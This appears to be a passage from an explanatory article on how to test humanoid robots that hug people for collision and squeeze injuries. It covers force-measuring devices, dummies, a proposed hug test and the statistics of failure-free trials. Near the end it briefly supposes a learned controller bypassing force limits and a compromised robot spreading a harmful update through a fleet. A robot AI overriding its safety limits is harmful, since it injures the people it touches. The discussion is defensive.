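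To judge the allegations, an engineer would need to know which part of the robot struck the sensor, how fast that part was moving and whether it was padded. The test report should also describe the sensor and its mounting, and list the reading from every repetition, because the highest of 50 readings means something different from their average.

The engineer would also need to know whether the robot can reach the tested speed in normal use. If the software normally limits the arm to a quarter of its top speed, an ordinary collision would produce about a quarter of the force. A test at top speed is still useful, because a fault could bypass that limit. If the refrigerator incident happened as Gruendel describes it, the robot was malfunctioning.

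Figure's statement includes no competing measurements. Figure introduced a newer robot, the Figure 03, in October 2025, so even a complete report on the Figure 02 would not show the current model's impact force.

### Springs and pads in place of a body

In 2023, ISO published ISO/PAS 5672, a specification for measuring contact between robots and people. The usual device imitates one part of the body, with a spring as stiff as that part, a rubber pad in place of skin and flesh, and a force sensor underneath. A pressure-sensitive film or a grid of small sensors on top measures how the force is spread. Falco, Marvel and Norcross (2012) presented an early device for measuring the forces of robot collisions in *Collaborative Robotics*.

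The tester first chooses a plausible contact, such as a forearm hitting someone's chest, and fits the matching spring and pad. The next step depends on whether the person could move away. COVR, a European project on robot safety, published instructions for both cases. *Test Robot Arm for Collision with Fixed Object* covers a trapped body part and has the tester mount the device on a stiff frame. *Test Robot Arm for Collision with a Movable Object* covers impacts in which the body part can recoil.

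The tester then runs the robot at its working speed, with its usual load, and records the force over time. The highest force in the first half second has to stay below the limit for brief impacts, and any force after that has to stay below the limit for sustained contact. The tester checks the pressure in the same way and repeats the run to see how much the results vary. At low speeds the force may climb almost steadily into a squeeze without a clear peak, so a tester who looked only for a spike could miss the most harmful part of a slow hug.

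Choosing the wrong setup can reverse the result. If an arm with an effective mass of 3 kilograms hits the hand device at 0.5 meters per second, the peak force is about 237 newtons with the device fixed to a frame but 97 newtons if it can recoil like a free hand. With the softer chest spring on the frame, the peak is 137 newtons, between the two hand values.

COVR's *Test Gripper for Limiting Physical Interaction Energy* (2021) applies the same idea to a gripper that closes on a hand. The following year, the chess robot in Moscow broke a boy's finger. A test like this could have shown how hard its gripper squeezed.

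These devices measure force on one part of the body at a time, but a hug presses on the chest, back and sides at once. Their results are also only as meaningful as the limits they are compared with. DGUV (2019), Germany's federation of accident insurers, notes that the pain threshold depends on the size and shape of the contact area, so its researchers used probes of several shapes. From 2015 to 2019, Fraunhofer IFF (2021), a research institute in Magdeburg, tested more than 100 people with a swinging pendulum and a device that presses on the skin. The institute used the results to calculate limits for brief and sustained contact on 29 parts of the body.

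Such studies have to stop well before serious injury. Design World describes one by Fraunhofer IFF that stopped when a volunteer reached the pain threshold or began to swell or bruise. Results from such studies can help designers prevent bruises, but they can't show when a skull would break.

### Gauges, mannequins, dummies and simulations

A handheld force gauge is cheap and works well for slow pushes, such as measuring how hard someone must push to open a robot's arms. It measures force at only one point, usually in one direction, and can miss the peak of a brief impact. When a 3-kilogram arm hits a forehead, the impact lasts about 11 milliseconds in the ISO model. A gauge that takes 100 readings a second could take one at the very start and the next at the very end, and register only about an eighth of the peak.

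A mannequin with pressure-sensing pads, like the one in the GentleHumanoid tests, can show where a robot presses throughout a hug and for how long. But the sensors miss any contact outside the pads, and a mannequin with a hard core doesn't compress like a ribcage. It also can't show whether a person could get out of the hug unless its limbs and torso can move.

Crash-test dummies are better for violent impacts. They have jointed bodies of realistic weight, and internal sensors measure head acceleration and chest compression. Technicians check a dummy by hitting it in a standard way. For one dummy the size of an average man, Humanetics' *THOR-50M DTI SBL-B Update* (2018) requires a peak force between 5,100 and 6,234 newtons when a probe strikes the head at about 2 meters per second. Two dummies that pass can therefore differ in peak force by more than a fifth.

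The ISO model predicts at most about 1,600 newtons for a forehead hit at that speed, however heavy the robot is, because it assumes a much softer surface. The dummy is probably the better guide for a hard blow, but its peak force alone doesn't show whether a skull would break. The probe is broad and flat, so it spreads the load far more than a robot's knuckle would.

Dummies are less useful for gentle contact. A chest built to measure a car crash may barely register a 30-newton hug, and it can't measure pain. In a talk at NIST, the US standards institute, a crash-dummy designer proposed developing a dummy specifically for contact between robots and people. To test hugs, it would need a soft surface and sensors for small forces.

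A physical phantom imitates the tissue itself, for example with silicone flesh over artificial ribs or a skull. It can tear or crack, so researchers can examine the damage directly. This makes it suitable for testing Gruendel's fracture claim, provided the artificial bone breaks at about the same load as real bone. But each broken phantom needs a replacement, which may not be identical. Silicone also doesn't tense up the way a frightened person's muscles do.

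Engineers can simulate a hug a million times without hurting anyone. In *We know how to build smarter robots*, Kolhar (2026) recommends many random trials for robots that learn by trial and error, and software that searches for situations where they fail. Kolhar tests the Figure 03's software and hardware at Figure, but wrote the article in a personal capacity.

Kolhar also suggests testing with the same random variations used in training. But if training and testing use the same simulator, both will have its errors. A policy trained to hug a virtual chest that is too soft will also pass its test on that chest. Engineers can look for such errors by repeating some of the simulated hugs on a dummy with sensors and comparing the forces. They can also connect the robot's real computers to a simulated body, which can reveal delays that a pure simulation leaves out.

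### How a hug could be tested

The following test, which is not in any existing standard, combines the measuring methods above with problems that came up in the hugging experiments and the injuries at shows.

The robot would hug padded, jointed dummies the size of a child, a small adult and a large adult. Each would have springs matched to the chest and back, and pressure sensors around the torso, neck and face. Motors would let the dummy pull away or go limp. The engineers would fix the robot's software version before the first hug and keep all the logs.

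| What the testers change | Example | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Size | A child-sized dummy after an adult-sized one | The arms close around the face or neck |
| Alignment | The dummy stands 10 cm to one side | One forearm or wrist takes most of the force |
| Movement | The dummy leans back, twists or goes limp | The arms hold on, or the robot loses its balance |
| Unmodeled load | A 1 kg weight on the forearm that the software doesn't know about | The robot mistakes the weight for contact |
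| Lost sensor | The camera image freezes as the arms close | The robot hugs where the person used to be |
| Loss of power | The testers cut the power during the squeeze | The arms lock, or the robot falls on the dummy |

The testers would record three main results. Peak force is how hard the arms or body hit the dummy. Sustained pressure is the highest pressure held on any square centimeter for at least half a second. Time to release runs from the dummy's first attempt to leave until both arms have stopped pressing and left enough room to step out. Time to release would reveal a problem like HuggieBot 3.0's uninterruptible squeeze, even if the force was low.

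The changes would also help testers identify what caused an injury. If the robot hugs safely until someone adds the weight, its model of its own body is probably wrong. A failure that occurs only when the camera freezes is a problem with perceiving the person. The testers could also start the hug too early to imitate a faulty command, and place a second dummy beside the first to see whether an elbow hits a bystander.

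Testers shouldn't hold the robot up with a strap during the power test, because the strap would prevent the fall they need to measure. Volunteers should take part in other tests only after the robot has passed with dummies, and they should never take part in the power test.

The test would combine three sizes, three alignments and three movements, and repeat each of the 27 combinations under four conditions (normal operation, an added weight, a frozen camera and a power cut). Ten hugs for each of the resulting 108 cases would total 1,080. HuggieBot sometimes gave 200 hugs in a day, and at that rate the test would take less than six days, plus the time needed to reset the robot after each power cut.

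A smaller laboratory might start with the riskiest combinations. Engineers often rank failures by multiplying scores for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. Kolhar points out that this can give a catastrophic failure the same score as a minor one. A failure that scores 10 for severity and 1 for the other two gets a total of 10, and so does one that scores 10 for difficulty of detection and 1 for the other two. By that method, an arm across a child's neck could rank no higher than a loose hug that nobody notices. The laboratory should therefore test for the most severe failures first, even if they seem unlikely.

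They would still have to decide what counts as a pass. For a healthy adult they could use the limits in ISO/TS 15066, but there are no equivalent limits for children. Until researchers establish some, tests with the child-sized dummy could show which of two robots hits less hard, but not whether either is safe.

### What 300 clean hugs prove

Suppose a robot gives 300 hugs and none of them goes wrong. If each hug has the same probability *p* of failing, independently of the others, the probability of *n* hugs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with the result, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, is the one that makes this probability 5 percent:

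(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 300 hugs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 1 in 100, which would mean two failures a day at 200 hugs a day.

| Hugs without a failure | Failure rate could still be | Testing time at 200 hugs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 1 in 10 | Less than a day |
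| 300 | About 1 in 100 | 1.5 days |
| 3,000 | About 1 in 1,000 | 15 days |
| 30,000 | About 1 in 10,000 | 150 days |

Hugging the same dummy in the same position 300 times is much weaker evidence, because it mainly shows that the robot can repeat one hug. The trials aren't independent samples of the people it will meet. The varied test is better, but it has only ten hugs for each combination. If all ten go well, the failure rate for that combination could still be as high as about 26 percent (the 3/*n* shortcut is too rough for so few trials). A robot could pass all 1,080 hugs and still hurt one in ten of the small children who twist away while its camera is frozen.

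### Testing again after an update

The calculation also assumes that the robot's controller stays the same. With a conventional program, an engineer can often identify which movements a change affects. Retraining a neural network can change every movement, so an update meant to improve walking could also make the arms stiffer. The calculation would then no longer apply, because the robot gave the 300 clean hugs with the old controller.

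In September 2026, Figure said that robots running version 2.5 of its Helix control software had completed 237 of 420 household tasks, about 56 percent, in homes they had not trained in, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. That result can't show how well the upcoming Helix 3 will do the same tasks, and a completion rate doesn't measure how hard a robot touches people.

Repeating 300 hugs after every update would take a day and a half, which a company could manage. Repeating 30,000 would take one robot five months, and the next update might arrive before the test ended. Engineers could shorten this by giving the old and new controllers the same recorded sensor readings and comparing their commands. They could then run the physical tests mainly on the hugs where the commands differ most, and repeat a random selection of the others in case the comparison missed something.

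The engineers could also keep the limits on force and speed in a separate controller that updates don't change. Earlier tests of those limits would remain useful, as long as the new policy couldn't bypass the limits. They would still have to retest balance and release.

Robots that keep learning after deployment are even harder to test because their controllers may change between hugs. Kolhar wants engineers to specify mathematically what these robots must never do and verify that learning can't override those limits. Kolhar also warns that in fleets that share what they learn, one compromised robot could send a harmful update to the rest. A company could reduce both risks by collecting new data but not updating the robots' controllers until the new version passes the hug test.
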